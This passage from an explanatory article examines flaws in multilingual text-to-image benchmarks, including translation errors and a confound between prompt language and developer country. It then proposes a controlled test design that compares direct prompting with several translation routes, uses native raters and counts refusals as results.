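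Some corrections are doubtful too. The two researchers who made them are not native speakers of Spanish or Japanese, though they consulted dictionaries and native speakers. They replaced the Chinese word for "men" with 很多人, which means "many people", and AltDiffusion's score fell by 41 points. They acknowledge that some of their changes to tone or formality are closer to nitpicking than correction.

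The errors matter a lot for single words but little for the averages. Adding up the published changes for AltDiffusion and dividing by 193 gives an improvement of less than half a point out of 100 in each language, so the large gaps that Saxon and Wang reported between languages remain.

In a comparison of the two routes, though, errors like these would favour translating first. The Chinese list has 表, a table of figures, where it should have the word for the piece of furniture. A generator prompted directly in Chinese may correctly draw a spreadsheet and get a low score. On the translation route, 表 becomes "table" again, and the generator gets a high score for drawing furniture, even though 表 doesn't mean that. Saxon and colleagues recommend translating whole sentences, such as "watch for falling rocks", so that the translator has some context.

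### A different language for each generator

*KnowVis* has every prompt in both Chinese and English, but each generator received prompts in only one language. Yu and colleagues gave Chinese prompts to the six generators developed in China, including Qwen-Image 2.0 and Seedream 5.0 Lite, and English prompts to the other four, including Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney V7.

Prompting each generator in the language of its developer's country is a sensible way to see it near its best, but it can't show the effect of language, because the language changes whenever the developer's country does. If Nano Banana 2 beats Seedream, the cause might be the generator, the English prompt, or the web search that the team left on for Nano Banana 2. Yu and colleagues say that the results are not a controlled comparison of Chinese and English, but a reader who sees only the ranking could easily miss this. The results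 also don't show how well Nano Banana 2 works when prompted in Chinese.

### A fairer test

A fair comparison would start with native speakers writing prompts for pictures they want, without working from an English text. Before seeing any picture, each writer would note what it should contain, including things too obvious to put in the prompt. The mix of prompts would match what people ordinarily ask for. A second set could focus on culture-specific terms, with its results reported separately.

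Each prompt would then go through both routes on the same generator, with the same starting noise. Commercial services often don't let users fix the noise, so testing them would require several pictures per prompt. Testers should turn off prompt revision, or at least record the revised text.

The translation route should be tested with three translators: an ordinary translation system, a language model told that the text is an image prompt, and a skilled human. The human translations would show how much of the loss comes from bad translation and how much from English itself. Every version should also be tested with and without a named place, as in the four wedding prompts, to separate the effect of the implied setting from other effects.

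| Text sent to the generator | No place named | Place named |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | ✓ | ✓ |
| Ordinary machine translation | ✓ | ✓ |
| Language model with instructions | ✓ | ✓ |
| Human translation | ✓ | ✓ |

Refusals should count as results. Imagen 3 blocked 290 of the 983 prompts in Nayak and colleagues' test, mostly under a policy against depicting children. If a service blocks prompts from one route more often, leaving out the blocked prompts would hide the fact that users of that route get an image less often.

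The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If the difference between the routes varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale, about 400 prompts are enough to measure the average difference to within 0.1 points (with 95% confidence). With eight versions of each prompt, one picture per version and three raters per picture, that makes 9,600 ratings for one language. Nayak and colleagues collected 10,911 for ten countries, so the full design is expensive but feasible. Once testers have checked automatic scores against these ratings, they could use the scores to cover more generators.

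The raters should come from the prompt writer's culture. For a Spanish prompt, that means the same country, not just the same language. They should see the original prompt, not the English translation, and shouldn't know which route produced which picture. The writer should be one of the raters, since only the writer knows what the prompt left out, such as whether a wedding was meant to be in Jaipur or Toronto.
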